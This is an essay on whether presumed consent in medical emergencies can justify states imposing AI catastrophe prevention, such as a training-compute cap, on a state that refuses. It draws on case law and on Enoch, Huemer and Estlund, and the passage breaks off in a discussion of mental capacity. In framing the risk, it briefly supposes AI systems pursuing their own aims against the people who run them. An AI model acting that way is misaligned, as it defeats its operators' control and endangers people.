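# Presumed consent in medical emergencies as a model for imposing AI catastrophe prevention

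## The emergency-treatment rule and the argument from it

An unconscious patient reaches a hospital after heavy bleeding. The patient will die without a blood transfusion but cannot agree to one or refuse it. If the doctor cannot find anyone with authority to decide for the patient, and knows of nothing to suggest that the patient would object, the doctor may transfuse at once. Lawyers call this rule the emergency exception. The usual justification is presumed consent, the working assumption that a person who cannot answer would agree.

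The same reasoning is appealing when states disagree about a shared danger. Suppose some governments believe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and others will not accept the rules meant to prevent it. If a doctor may save a patient who never consented, perhaps a group of states may impose protective rules on a state that never consented, because its people would surely want to survive. How far the comparison holds depends on whether the conditions that make the doctor's act lawful have any counterpart between states.

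### The elements of the rule

The emergency rule is an exception to a strict prohibition on treating patients without consent. Under common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries), a doctor who does so commits a battery, even if the treatment is medically sound. The best-known statement of the prohibition is from the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1914 that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to their own body. The case concerned Mary Schloendorff, who testified that she had never agreed to her operation at New York Hospital. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), an article that draws on the hospital's archive, concludes that her testimony was almost certainly true. In the same passage in which he stated the right, Cardozo made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the operation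 cannot wait until somebody can consent.

Later judges broke the exception into parts. Kapala (2006), an Illinois appeal judge, gave a clear list of four requirements in *In re Estate of Darlene Allen*. There must be a medical emergency. The treatment must be necessary to protect the patient's health. It must be impossible or impractical to obtain consent from either the patient or someone authorised to consent for them. And there must be no reason to believe that the patient would decline the treatment if given the opportunity. The last requirement comes from section 892D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs.

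That case shows that some elements of the rule can be met without the others. In July 1999 police brought Darlene Allen to a hospital in Rockford, Illinois, after she had driven along a bike path and hit a tree. She was carrying her sister's bottle of muscle relaxant, with pills missing, and she was drowsy, slurring her words and fighting the staff. The emergency doctor feared a dangerous mixture of drugs, judged her unable to decide, and had nurses take blood and urine by force. He conceded that he did not know she needed immediate treatment, only that she might. Kapala still accepted that there was an emergency, because no medical expert had contradicted the doctor, and that Allen could not decide for herself. Another judge on the panel thought the emergency was open to dispute. The court nevertheless overturned the ruling that had ended the case in favour of the hospital's side. The hospital's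 side had offered no evidence that it was impractical to reach someone with authority to consent, such as the sister whose name was on the bottle, and it was unclear from the record whether the doctor had reason to expect a refusal.

Patients usually fall under the rule because they lack decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a decision and to communicate a choice. The court in *Canterbury v Spence*, a leading American decision of 1972, spoke of patients who are "unconscious or otherwise incapable of consenting". But section 892D also covers people who have capacity, if the danger leaves no opportunity to ask them. The legal scholar Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, gives the example of a pedestrian who has stopped in the road to read a text message. A bystander sees a car coming and tackles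 him, breaking his arm. The bystander is not liable for the injury, although the pedestrian could have answered if there had been a few more seconds to ask him. This matters for any comparison with states, which are never unconscious, because someone who claims that a state cannot consent might mean that there is too little time to ask it, not that it lacks capacity.

Marshall (1999), in *Ian Shine, administrator vs. Jose Vega & another*, wrote for the highest court of Massachusetts that a doctor may presume consent "if, and only if" the patient is incapable of consenting and time or circumstances do not permit the doctor to obtain a family member's consent. A doctor who could have asked an unconscious patient's spouse, and did not, therefore cannot presume consent. An authorised relative's agreement is real consent given on the patient's behalf, whereas the emergency exception, as Kapala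 puts it, is a means of doing without consent altogether.

The *Canterbury* court, which Marshall quotes, required that the harm from leaving the patient untreated be imminent and outweigh any harm that the treatment threatens. According to LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception*, the narrowest definition among American states requires a threat to "life or limb", while many states also count a threat of serious permanent injury. LSU Law Center's 1993 text of the same title warns against stretching the rule to chronically ill patients who cannot decide. A cardiac arrest on the ward is an emergency, but routine care over months is not, and a patient who needs it should have a legal guardian.

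The rule causes little difficulty when every element is plainly present. In *Ksypka v. Cox*, a Massachusetts court found that the exception clearly covered the treatment of a man who lay unconscious on the floor of a YMCA after a coronary event. If an element is in doubt, the person who acted bears the burden. The *Canterbury* court required a doctor who relies on a privilege to produce the evidence for it, because the doctor is claiming an exemption from a general rule and usually has the relevant facts. Marshall applied the same allocation to the emergency exception.

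### Presumed will and best interests

Lawyers give two accounts of why the doctor may act. The Cormac Trust's *The legal status of those who attempt resuscitation* (2006) treats them as separate defences. Under "implied consent", the doctor may treat because the patient would agree if conscious and able to decide. Under necessity, the doctor may treat because treatment is in the patient's best interests, meaning that it will save the patient's life, improve the patient's condition or keep it from getting worse.

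For the bleeding patient both questions have the same answer, so emergency staff don't have to choose between them. The questions must be treated separately when a person would choose something that is bad for them or has never been able to form a preference. Thommen's *Consent* sets out the explicit order of priority in Swiss law for such cases. Representatives who decide for an adult without capacity must follow the wishes that the adult expressed earlier. They may consider the adult's objective interests only if nobody knows those wishes, or if the adult could never express any, for example because of a severe mental disability since birth.

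American courts mostly justify the exception by what the patient would presumably want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes emergency treatment of a patient whose wishes are unknown as serving the spirit of informed consent. But the presumption is based on what people in general want, since the doctor has usually never met the patient. The LSU Law Center calls this a "reasonable man" standard, under which courts assume that a reasonable person would want emergency care unless the patient has given notice of a refusal. Information about the individual patient therefore matters mainly when it defeats the presumption.

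A 2017 draft of the third *Restatement*, which the American Law Institute had not yet approved, combined both ideas in one rule. The rescuer must reasonably believe that the risk to life or health substantially outweighs the person's interest in avoiding the contact, and that there is no time to get actual consent. The rescuer must also have no reason to believe the person would have refused. Simons, the project's chief reporter, classifies the whole emergency doctrine as an unusually compelling case of presumed consent.

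Anyone who applies the rule to states has to say whether they are relying on presumed will or best interests. If they rely on presumed will, the state's own attitudes determine whether intervention is justified, even when other governments consider those attitudes foolish. The state's attitudes matter much less if the justification is its best interests. A coalition that overrides a state's choice for that state's own good is then practising paternalism, a charge that an appeal to consent might have helped it avoid.

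### Kinds of consent

Courts often use "implied consent" loosely for several different things, as Simons complains. This is harmless in most hospital cases, but in an argument about states it can make it seem that they have tacitly agreed when they have not agreed at all.

Express consent is actual agreement given in words or by an unmistakable act, as when a patient signs a form for a named operation or nods when the surgeon asks. Implied consent, in the strict sense, is also actual agreement, but others have to infer it from conduct. Thommen's example is a regular customer who sits down in front of his hairdresser without a word and gets the usual haircut.

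Consent is presumed when a person has not actually agreed. In an example that Simons uses, two acquaintances are camping, and one falls asleep by the fire and starts to shiver. The other lays a sleeping bag over him, knowing that he has not agreed to it. That knowledge distinguishes the case from an honest mistake about consent. In an old American case, a ship's passenger who privately did not want a vaccination stood in the queue and held out her arm, so the person who vaccinated her could reasonably believe that she agreed. A doctor treating an unconscious patient has no such belief and acts on a prediction that the patient would agree.

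Hypothetical consent is the claim that someone would agree under stated conditions, such as being conscious, informed or rational. For example, a patient might turn down an operation because he wrongly thinks it will leave him paralysed. His doctor says he would agree if he understood the facts. That may be true, but philosophers have long disputed whether it gives the doctor any moral permission to operate. The doctor's claim also goes further than the presumption behind the emergency exception. A doctor who presumes that the bleeding patient would accept blood imagines only that the patient can answer, with his beliefs and values unchanged. The claim about the mistaken patient depends on imagining him with different beliefs.

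Legal and philosophical accounts also differ on how strong the prediction must be. The legal tests require only that the doctor have no reason to expect a refusal. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes at length, required more. His example is a man with his back to an oncoming truck, whom a passer-by shoves out of the way because there is no time to shout. Feinberg thought that the passer-by may act if the evidence that the man would agree is "overwhelmingly strong", there is no chance to ask him, and the shove averts a serious loss rather than merely bringing him some benefit. The legal standard would be much easier for a coalition of states to meet than Feinberg's.

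In Swiss criminal law, later endorsement, meaning approval that a person gives after the act, comes too late to justify it. Thommen imagines an owner who wanted to keep her bicycle but is pleased to find, after its theft, that the insurance money will buy her a new one. The thief has still committed a completed theft.

States can consent in most of these ways. A state that ratifies a treaty consents expressly. A state that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors without signing anything arguably gives implied consent to the inspections, at least while they last. A state that is grateful years later for a rule others forced on it has endorsed the rule but has not consented to it. The cases that matter for AI are those in which a state has done none of these things and somebody proposes to act anyway.

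### AI catastrophe and the training-cap example

People who worry about an AI catastrophe generally use the phrase to mean an event in which AI systems cause or enable death and destruction on a vast scale, up to human extinction, or in which people permanently lose control of these systems. They fear routes that include deliberate misuse, such as designing a pathogen, and systems that pursue their own aims against the wishes of the people who run them. The harm would spread beyond the country where it began. Experts disagree, sometimes enormously, about how likely such a catastrophe is.

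A legislature can regulate the danger within its own country without asking each person. Nobody thinks a change to traffic rules needs every citizen's consent, even if it affects many lives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. No such legislature exists between countries. State sovereignty is a state's legal right to decide matters within its jurisdiction and to be bound only by rules it has accepted. A treaty does not ordinarily bind a state that has not joined it.

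Governments can still put pressure on an unwilling state. They can let a foreign company sell AI products in their markets only if its operations at home follow the rules. They can use export controls to block sales of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to any country that will not accept the limits. Members of a treaty can treat an outsider's breach of its limits as grounds for sanctions or harsher measures. A government can also threaten to disable a data centre, by cyberattack or by force, if a forbidden project goes ahead.

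These methods differ in how much they need a justification like the doctor's. A state has no general claim to buy another state's chips, just as a patient has no general claim to a stranger's help, and merely refusing to sell is not comparable to operating on someone. Refusing a sale to force a change in the buyer's domestic policy is already a different act. Sabotage on another state's territory resembles surgery closely enough that the absence of consent becomes the central objection.

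To test the comparison, imagine a coalition of states that has agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one AI model. In training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data. The largest training runs fill big data centres for weeks or months, so inspectors have some hope of detecting them. The coalition wants its inspectors in every large data centre in the world, but one state with a capable AI industry declines to join. Its government functions normally, and its scientists have read the coalition's evidence. Its officials call the danger speculative and say that the cap would protect the coalition's commercial lead.

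The coalition imposes the cap anyway. It withholds chips and market access until the state admits inspectors, and warns that any data centre that exceeds the limit will stop working. When the state protests, the coalition replies that a catastrophe would kill the state's own people too, and that they would have agreed to the cap if they had been able to decide.

### The argument by analogy

No one appears to have argued at length that the emergency exception justifies imposing AI rules. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, which takes the conditions of the medical rule one at a time and applies them to the training cap.

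1. The state cannot now give or withhold valid agreement to the cap, because it lacks the capacity to decide about the danger or because there is no time to ask it.
2. The coalition cannot get an answer in time from anyone else with authority to decide for the state.
3. An AI catastrophe that would gravely harm the state's own people is imminent, and waiting for agreement would let it happen.
4. The cap and the inspections are necessary to avert that harm, go no further than is necessary, and cost the state's people much less than the catastrophe would.
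5. The coalition has no reason to believe that the state would decline the cap if it had the opportunity to decide.
6. Whatever permits a doctor to treat a patient when these conditions hold also permits a coalition to impose a rule on a state when they hold.
7. Therefore the coalition may impose the training cap on the state without its agreement.

The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject at least one premise. In the example, the premise about refusal looks false, because the government has had the chance to decide and has refused. Defenders of the cap can respond in several ways, each of which changes the argument. They can say that the patient is the population, not the government, and that the population would accept what its officials reject. They then have to show what millions of people would choose, and why a foreign coalition is entitled to act on that choice against their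 own government's decision. Defenders can also say that the government refused because it misjudged the danger, but this replaces presumed consent with the more ambitious claim about what a better-informed state would want. Finally, they can drop consent and appeal to the harm that an uncapped state might do to everyone else, as a state does when it invokes the plea of necessity in international law. That may well be the better argument, but it doesn't rely on the analogy with an unconscious patient.

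The premise that extends the doctor's permission to coalitions also needs its own argument. A doctor normally has no stake in the patient's affairs and answers to a court if the judgment was bad. The coalition's members compete with the state on which they would impose prevention measures, and some of their companies would profit from its compliance. These differences weaken the reasons for trusting the coalition's own account of the emergency, though they don't rule out extending the permission, since a doctor with a financial interest might still be right about a transfusion.

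The argument is appealing partly because the law is more lenient towards unnecessary treatment than towards a failure to treat. The LSU Law Center describes a sick child whom a neighbour brings to hospital while the parents are away. If the staff treat the child and there was no emergency, a jury will seldom punish them for helpful care given in good faith. If they withhold treatment and the child dies, they will have great trouble defending themselves. A coalition could likewise reason that an unnecessary cap would only slow progress for some years, while failing to impose a necessary one could mean losing everything. But the leniency towards doctors covers only treatment to which neither the patient nor anyone with legal authority has specifically objected.

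Under the medical rule, the coalition would bear the burden of proof and would have to establish every premise. Most public argument over AI risk concerns the premise that catastrophe is imminent, but proving that premise would not settle what may be done about the danger. In Darlene Allen's case, the court accepted the doctor's word that there was an emergency, and the hospital still could not win without a trial.

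## What it adds that someone would have agreed

The coalition tells the protesting state that its people would have agreed to the cap. Even if that is true, the coalition has to explain why it matters, because nobody in that state did agree.

### Two objections to hypothetical consent

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who was criticising John Rawls's attempt to derive principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker sort. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) explains why the same seems true of consent. Consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it. If a woman tells her neighbour that he may take her ladder, she makes it permissible for him to take it. If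 she would have said yes but he never asked, she has not used her power, and he takes the ladder without permission. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to being thirsty when there is no water, where it doesn't help that there would have been water if things had been different.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and several later philosophers object for another reason. They ask why the bleeding patient would have agreed to a transfusion. Presumably she wants to go on living, fears death, and cares about people and projects she can return to only if she survives. Those already look like good reasons for the doctor to transfuse. If they are, the doctor can act on them directly, and it adds nothing to say that she would have agreed.

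Enoch turns this objection into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the transfusion, it runs as follows.

1. The doctor may transfuse in virtue of the fact that the patient would have consented.
2. The patient would have consented in virtue of her underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
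4. Therefore the doctor may transfuse in virtue of the patient's underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

An opponent cannot plausibly deny that something explains the hypothetical consent. We ask what someone would accept if conscious or well informed because people in those conditions respond better to the relevant reasons. Enoch thinks it is also hard to deny that the "in virtue of" relation is transitive without some account of why transitivity fails. A more promising objection is that "in virtue of" may change its meaning between the premises. If the patient would have agreed only because of a superstition about the doctor, the superstition would cause her consent but would not count in favour of transfusing her. Enoch therefore concentrates on cases in which the person would agree for good reasons.

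Someone who accepts the argument can still use hypothetical consent as evidence. Christians who ask what Jesus would do may treat his choice as a reliable sign of what is right without thinking that his choice makes it right. Enoch suggests that hypothetical consent may work like this when little is at stake, as when one train passenger gently touches another to wake her at the last stop. A coalition could likewise treat a population's likely acceptance of the cap as a sign that the cap is good for that population. But a government with better evidence about the cap's effects could then disregard the sign.

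Together the objections create a dilemma. Enoch builds it on Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories that appeal to a person's will and those that appeal to the person's reasons. If the coalition appeals to the state's will, it has to admit that the state never agreed to the cap. If it appeals to the state's reasons, it could argue from those reasons directly and leave consent out.

### Different reasons for the same consent

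Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument up to and including its fourth step but rejects the inference to the last. He begins his reply with an example from science. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If the substance would have affected an organism in the same way with any of those structures, a biologist explains the effect better by saying that the substance is soluble than by describing its particular structure. Solubility therefore helps explain the effect, even though it depends on the underlying structure.

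Hypothetical consent might work in the same way. The patient could have agreed out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors, a sense of duty to her family, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. Suppose the doctor may transfuse in roughly all the cases where she would have agreed, and only in those. Then the permissible cases have her hypothetical consent in common, and her reason for agreeing makes no difference. We already treat actual consent this way, since a surgeon with a valid signature doesn't usually need to know why the patient signed.

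The reply blocks one argument against hypothetical consent but, as Enoch says, does not establish that hypothetical consent matters. It also works better for some imagined conditions than for others. If we imagine only that the patient is conscious, we leave her reasons as they are. The same may be true if we imagine that a man about to step onto a dangerous bridge knows its condition, because we don't care why he would then change his plans. But if we ask what a citizen would accept if he were rational, we may already be asking which reasons are good ones, and the Transitivity Argument applies again.

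The coalition might make the safer claim that the state would accept the cap if it were well informed. But the state's scientists have already read the coalition's evidence. Unless the coalition can name a fact they lack, "well informed" just means drawing the coalition's conclusion from the same evidence. The coalition would then be making a claim about what the scientists ought to believe, which it would have to defend with its reasons for thinking AI dangerous.

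### The unconscious Christian Scientist

Enoch's main evidence that hypothetical consent sometimes matters is a comparison between two unconscious patients. Both need a blood transfusion to survive, and neither has consented or refused. The ordinary patient would agree if she were awake. The other, whom Enoch describes as a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against transfusion, would refuse. He stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. If only actual consent and the patient's welfare counted, the cases would be morally alike. Enoch isn't sure that the doctor must let the Christian Scientist die, but he is confident that treating her differs morally in some way from treating the ordinary patient. The natural way to describe the difference is that only the ordinary patient would have agreed.

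Thomson suggests that if the doctor should not transfuse the Christian Scientist, it is because surviving that way would be bad for her. Enoch disagrees, because a believer might admit that she would be better off alive and still hold that her religion forbids the treatment, just as someone might keep a promise she would profit from breaking.

Enoch then adds a patient who would also refuse, but because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may transfuse this man when he is unconscious. Since both patients would have said no, their answers cannot explain the whole difference between the two cases. Rationality doesn't explain it either, since we can suppose that both refusals are irrational. Later endorsement also doesn't explain it, because Enoch thinks the Christian Scientist's case would still differ from the anxious man's even if she would be perfectly happy with the transfusion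 afterwards.

Enoch explains the difference by how deep each refusal goes. The anxious man may see his fear as an affliction and wish he could overcome it. The Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment, wants to act on it, and thinks of it as part of who she is. Enoch borrows this account from Harry Frankfurt, who analysed how people endorse or reject their own desires. Fainting removes the main obstacle to treating the anxious man, because nobody has to hold him down. A doctor who treated the Christian Scientist after she fainted would still be acting against something central to her, and Enoch calls this an assault on the self.

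One might object that her commitments alone explain why the doctor should hold back, which would make her hypothetical consent redundant again. Enoch replies that the two are very closely connected. A different faith that led her to refuse would give the doctor the same reason to hold back, whether or not it was true. To separate commitments from hypothetical consent, he imagines an unconscious believer who is just as devout but would have lost his nerve and asked for blood. His commitments favour leaving him untreated, while his hypothetical consent favours treating him. Enoch admits that he doesn't know what the doctor should do. But the case seems to differ both from that of the steadfast believer and from that of a patient with no religious objection, which suggests that commitments and hypothetical consent each matter.

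### Nonalienation and the final say

Enoch asks why actual consent matters in order to find out when hypothetical consent can replace it. Part of his answer is what he calls nonalienation, the interest people have in living by their own deep commitments. This interest is largely safe when others treat people in ways they would accept on the basis of those commitments. When nonalienation is the concern, then, hypothetical consent can sometimes serve as well as actual consent.

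But consent also protects a person's final say, meaning their claim that a decision is theirs to make. Enoch illustrates this with a family dinner. His daughter is worried about his health and won't pass him the salt. He explains that he understands the risk, that it's his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy by failing to respect his final say, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. He may even care more deeply about his health than about the taste of his food.

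Hypothetical consent cannot satisfy this claim. If the decision is his and he has made it, it does not matter that he would have decided differently in other circumstances. Enoch therefore thinks Dworkin's objection is right about the final say and wrong about nonalienation. This would explain why hypothetical consent can seem both obviously important and obviously empty.

The distinction also accounts for his judgments about the patients.

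| Patient | Has the patient made a decision? | Would treatment violate a deep commitment? | Enoch's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | No | No | The doctor may transfuse |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | No | No | The doctor may transfuse |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes | Morally problematic, perhaps permissible |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Yes, a refusal | No | Unsure |
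| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes, a refusal | Yes | Unsure, but worse than overriding the anxious patient |

Enoch thinks that in politics we care about both concerns, but especially about the final say. If a political dispute reaches an impasse and one side coerces the other, it would be absurd for the winners to say that the losers' liberty is intact because the policy fits the losers' deeper commitments. Enoch concedes that such a fit would count in the policy's favour. But a dictatorship whose policies suit everyone's commitments is still a dictatorship if the governed have no say. He concludes that accounts that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

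### What this means for the training cap

Like the man who wants the salt, the state in the example has heard the warning and given its answer. If the decision belongs to the state, the coalition cannot respect that decision by pointing to the answer the state would have given under other conditions.

Enoch allows a little flexibility. If a composer has apparently made a slip in a score, a musician who corrects it may be respecting her authority over the music. But if she insists that the note is right, he can no longer claim to be respecting her authority by changing it, even if the change would suit her deeper musical aims. A coalition could perhaps correct an obvious clerical error in a state's declaration of its data centres on similar grounds, but it couldn't treat a considered refusal of the cap as a slip.

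However, Enoch writes about persons, and a state is not a person with a self to protect. Its legal claim to decide rests on sovereignty, but its moral claim probably depends on its citizens' interest in being governed through institutions that answer to them. A dictatorship's refusal may therefore deserve less respect than a democracy's. But a cap imposed from abroad would still leave the dictator's subjects without a say, because on this subject it would replace one ruler they did not choose with another.

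The coalition has a better case on nonalienation. Most people are surely more committed to their children's survival than to their country's lead in AI, so a cap that protected their children would fit their commitments far better than a foreign religion would. The inspections might not fit as well, because people in a country that won independence from a colonial power may regard freedom from foreign officials as part of their national identity. For them, a limit on computing power could be like an unwelcome needle, but foreign inspectors in their data centres could violate something much closer to a faith. The coalition would do better to find a way to verify the cap without using its own inspectors.

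It would also have to find out what those commitments are. Enoch notes that we may not want even our own state judging which of our commitments are central. A coalition of foreign governments is likely to understand the population less well than its own state does, and it wants a particular answer.

### Huemer's conditions

The philosopher Michael Huemer uses the unconscious patient to attack the idea that citizens must obey governments because they would have agreed to them. *So what if I would agree?*, a Practical Ethics blog post on his book *The Problem of Political Authority*, sets out two conditions that he thinks a hypothetical agreement must meet. First, actual agreement must be impossible to obtain, so a surgeon who knocked out a conscious patient in order to operate would be committing an assault, whatever the patient would have said. Second, the hypothetical agreement must not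 depend on a significant change in the person's values, so if a patient's religion forbids all surgery, the surgeon can't appeal to what the patient would say after abandoning the religion.

Huemer thinks governments fail both tests. They could ask their citizens, and some citizens want a different form of government or none, so they would never agree without changing their values. Someone could still defend surgery that fails these tests but, as Practical Ethics points out, they would have to rely on something other than hypothetical agreement.

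The training cap clearly fails the condition about asking, since the coalition has asked and received an answer. The condition about values is harder to apply. According to Mazik (2022), in *Does the state have the right to coerce?*, a review of the same book, the assumed consent must be consistent with a person's philosophical beliefs. An estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe does not seem to be a value or a philosophical belief. If the state differs from the coalition only over the odds, the coalition could say that it is imagining only a change in the state's information. But if both governments put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred, and the state would rather accept that risk than give up the economic growth, more information would not change its answer. The coalition would have to imagine a state that weighed safety and growth differently, which Huemer rules out.

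A defender of social contract theory can fall back on the claim that any reasonable person would agree. Huemer replies, as Mazik also reports, that an employer may offer a job on terms so fair and attractive that no one could reasonably turn it down, and still may not force anyone to take it. Similarly, a coalition that drafts a treaty every reasonable state would sign has a strong argument in negotiations, but the treaty's fairness does not by itself entitle the coalition to enforce it on a state that won't sign.

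A reader of the Practical Ethics post objected that people would accept almost any decent government to escape chaos. The reply under the post was that this justifies government by its good consequences rather than by agreement. The same reply applies to a coalition that says everyone would accept the cap to avoid extinction.

### The limited force of hypothetical consent

Hypothetical consent might make an act less wrong even if it cannot make the act permissible. Enoch credits Arthur Kuflik with the point that hypothetical consent can be morally relevant even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for any particular moral status. Actual consent sometimes has this partial effect. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong will probably still think it less wrong to punch a willing opponent than an unwilling one. If the refusing state's population would accept the cap, that could make imposing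 it less wrong without making it right.

Cynthia Stark argues that hypothetical consent can matter without doing the job of actual consent. As Enoch understands her, it may affect a person's own reasons for action without directly changing what others are permitted to do to her. In politics, those reasons may then affect how others are permitted to treat her. Enoch isn't persuaded by Stark's use of this idea to interpret Rawls, but the distinction between a person's reasons and other people's permissions is useful for the training cap. If the state's officials came to see that they would accept the cap under better conditions for judging it, they would have a reason to change their minds. The coalition could press that reason on them in negotiations, but it would not yet have permission to act without their agreement.

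### Estlund's void refusals

The coalition's most ambitious defence would be that the state's refusal doesn't count. Estlund (2005) supplies the theory for this in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. He notices that philosophers who base authority on consent say it is void if it was coerced, or if the person was seriously mistaken about what they were agreeing to. Many would also void a sincere agreement to become a slave. Yet they treat every refusal as effective, even if it is morally wrong. Estlund proposes that a wrongful refusal is sometimes void too, so that the person is under authority just as if they had agreed. He calls this normative consent.

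Estlund's example is set after a plane crash. A flight attendant helping the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe wrongly refuses to consent. If authority always needs actual consent, Joe has escaped her authority by behaving badly. Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe must obey.

By authority, Estlund means the moral power to require an action by commanding it, which goes beyond Joe's duty to help. This power can survive some mistakes. If the flight attendant orders Joe to fetch bandages when it would be wiser to secure drinking water, Joe should normally fetch the bandages, unless the stakes are especially high. Estlund also thinks that a person can come under authority without having a chance to consent. If a refusal would have been void, a chance to refuse would not have changed what the person must do.

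Normative consent could therefore bind both states that refused the cap and states that nobody consulted. A state that refused could not escape the cap merely by showing that the coalition had set it somewhat too low.

### Whether a state's refusal would be void

For the theory to apply, it must be wrong for the state to refuse. Estlund does not think a project's importance is enough to make refusal wrong. Even if someone's religion were true and a temple to his god would have great value, other people would have no duty to obey his orders to build it. A rescuer trying to save someone from drowning does have a claim on others' help. Preventing mass death is much more like the rescue than like building the temple, so if the state had good reason to accept that its training runs endangered people, refusing any cap would probably be wrong.

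That would not yet show that the state had to accept this coalition's authority. Joe can see the wreckage, and the flight attendant has relevant training and no apparent interest in ordering him about. The state's officials, however, dispute the emergency and distrust the coalition's motives. Estlund allows an authority to be fallible, but his example of a state that collects taxes for defence relies on that state making a proper and competent effort to be fair. If the coalition wrote the cap to suit its own companies, a state could refuse the coalition's authority without doing wrong, even if AI were as dangerous as the coalition says.

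Some wrongful refusals also keep their force. If a man has borrowed a friend's car several times, he may be wrong to refuse to lend her his own, but she still may not take it. A refusal of sex, even a wrongful one, always forbids the other person to proceed. By contrast, Estlund thinks that if one roommate never lets the other play the stereo, the refusals eventually become void. He admits that he has no general criterion for sorting these cases, but he observes that voiding the refusal of the car or of sex would allow someone to interfere with another person's property or body.

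Voiding a refusal of authority has no such effect. In Estlund's account, it creates a duty to obey commands if someone issues them, but it doesn't permit anyone to do anything, not even to issue the commands. Applied to the training cap, it would at most morally require the state to keep its training runs below the limit and to admit inspectors when told to. The coalition would still need a separate justification for sending inspectors in by force or sabotaging a data centre. It most needed the analogy with the doctor for those acts, since a doctor who transfuses an unconscious patient also acts without giving an order.

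Political philosophers mark this difference by separating authority from legitimacy. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that a state has authority if its commands can create duties, and it is legitimate if the process that produced those commands permits it to issue and enforce them. Estlund sets a demanding test for legitimacy. In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), he argues that a political justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, his broader substitute for "reasonable". People who want to coerce others on the basis of a disputed doctrine may be correct, he writes, "but what makes them boss?" In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he adds that even a possible qualified objection defeats a justification, because people who accept a policy today may reasonably change their minds.

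These principles concern governments and their own citizens. If we extend them to states, the coalition could not enforce the cap as long as scepticism about AI catastrophe was a qualified view. Experts disagree too widely for the coalition to dismiss all scepticism as unreasonable. Estlund has no general account of which views qualify, so the coalition could argue that the evidence had disqualified some sceptical views. It would still struggle to claim that it knows best. Estlund rejects giving extra votes to the educated, partly because educated people tend to share other traits, such as wealth, that might bias them in ways we cannot check. Similarly, a coalition of the states that know most about AI would probably include those with the most to gain from controlling it.

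Another of Estlund's remarks helps the coalition more. A sane person can forbid sex for any reason, however absurd, but Estlund doubts that refusing state coercion works the same way. If he is right, a government that refused the cap for a ridiculous reason might not be able to block enforcement. But the government in the example has given reasons that many informed people share.

### Whether normative consent collapses into its reasons

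Enoch thinks the Transitivity Argument is especially threatening to normative consent. Other accounts ask what people would agree to if they were awake or informed, whereas Estlund asks what they would agree to if they acted as morality requires. This condition already includes a moral judgment, so whatever makes the refusal wrong seems able to justify the authority by itself. Enoch cites Gopal Sreenivasan, a critic of normative consent, for the same line of thought. He also says that his own objection needs more discussion to establish.

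Estlund anticipated the difficulty and replies that whether one must accept a new authority is a different question from whether one is already under it. For example, a driver asks her passenger to agree to follow reasonable instructions about caring for the car. Refusing might be so rude that it would be wrong, but rudeness is not itself a source of authority. The rudeness of refusing makes agreement morally required, and that requirement creates the authority. Estlund thus denies that whenever one fact is a sufficient moral basis for a second, and the second for a third, the first is a sufficient moral basis for the third. Enoch considers this denial a disadvantage of the view. Estlund also says that the burden is on his critics to show that some more direct basis of authority is always present.

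Edmundson (2011) argues in *Consent & Its Cousins* that consent theories have too few of the virtues of real consent to establish a duty to obey the state. He also notes that Estlund relies partly on the burden of proof to justify preferring normative consent to a simpler theory, and Estlund accepts that complaints of this kind are fair.

A simpler theory of the training cap is that the state must not endanger other people. If the danger is serious enough to void a refusal, it seems serious enough to require the state to stop dangerous training, regardless of consent. That duty lets the state judge for itself which training runs are dangerous. Normative consent would add a duty to obey the coalition's cap, even when the state's own scientists could show that the cap was somewhat too low. A competent government has most reason to resist that extra duty, and it is hard to see why refusing it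 would be wrong if the state were willing to set a safe limit of its own.

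## Who counts as unable to decide

The coalition's argument starts from the premise that the state cannot validly accept or refuse the cap. The coalition could defend this premise by claiming that the state lacks decision-making capacity. The state's refusal would then have no more legal force than a delirious patient's protests, and the coalition would not need Estlund's theory of how a competent refusal can be void.

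### How courts test capacity

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, courts in England and Wales must assume that a person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help them do so, and an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*, one doctor in a dispute over an amputation wrote that the patient had not clearly shown that she had considered the operation. Another wrote that one "needs to be certain of her capacity". The judge thought that these phrases did not fit well with the burden of proof, because they implied that the patient had to show she could decide.

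The test concerns one decision at one time, so a person may be unable to manage investments but still able to refuse surgery. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to decide if they lack any one of four abilities (to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision). The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice. A person who can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures counts as understanding it, and remembering it for a short time may be enough.

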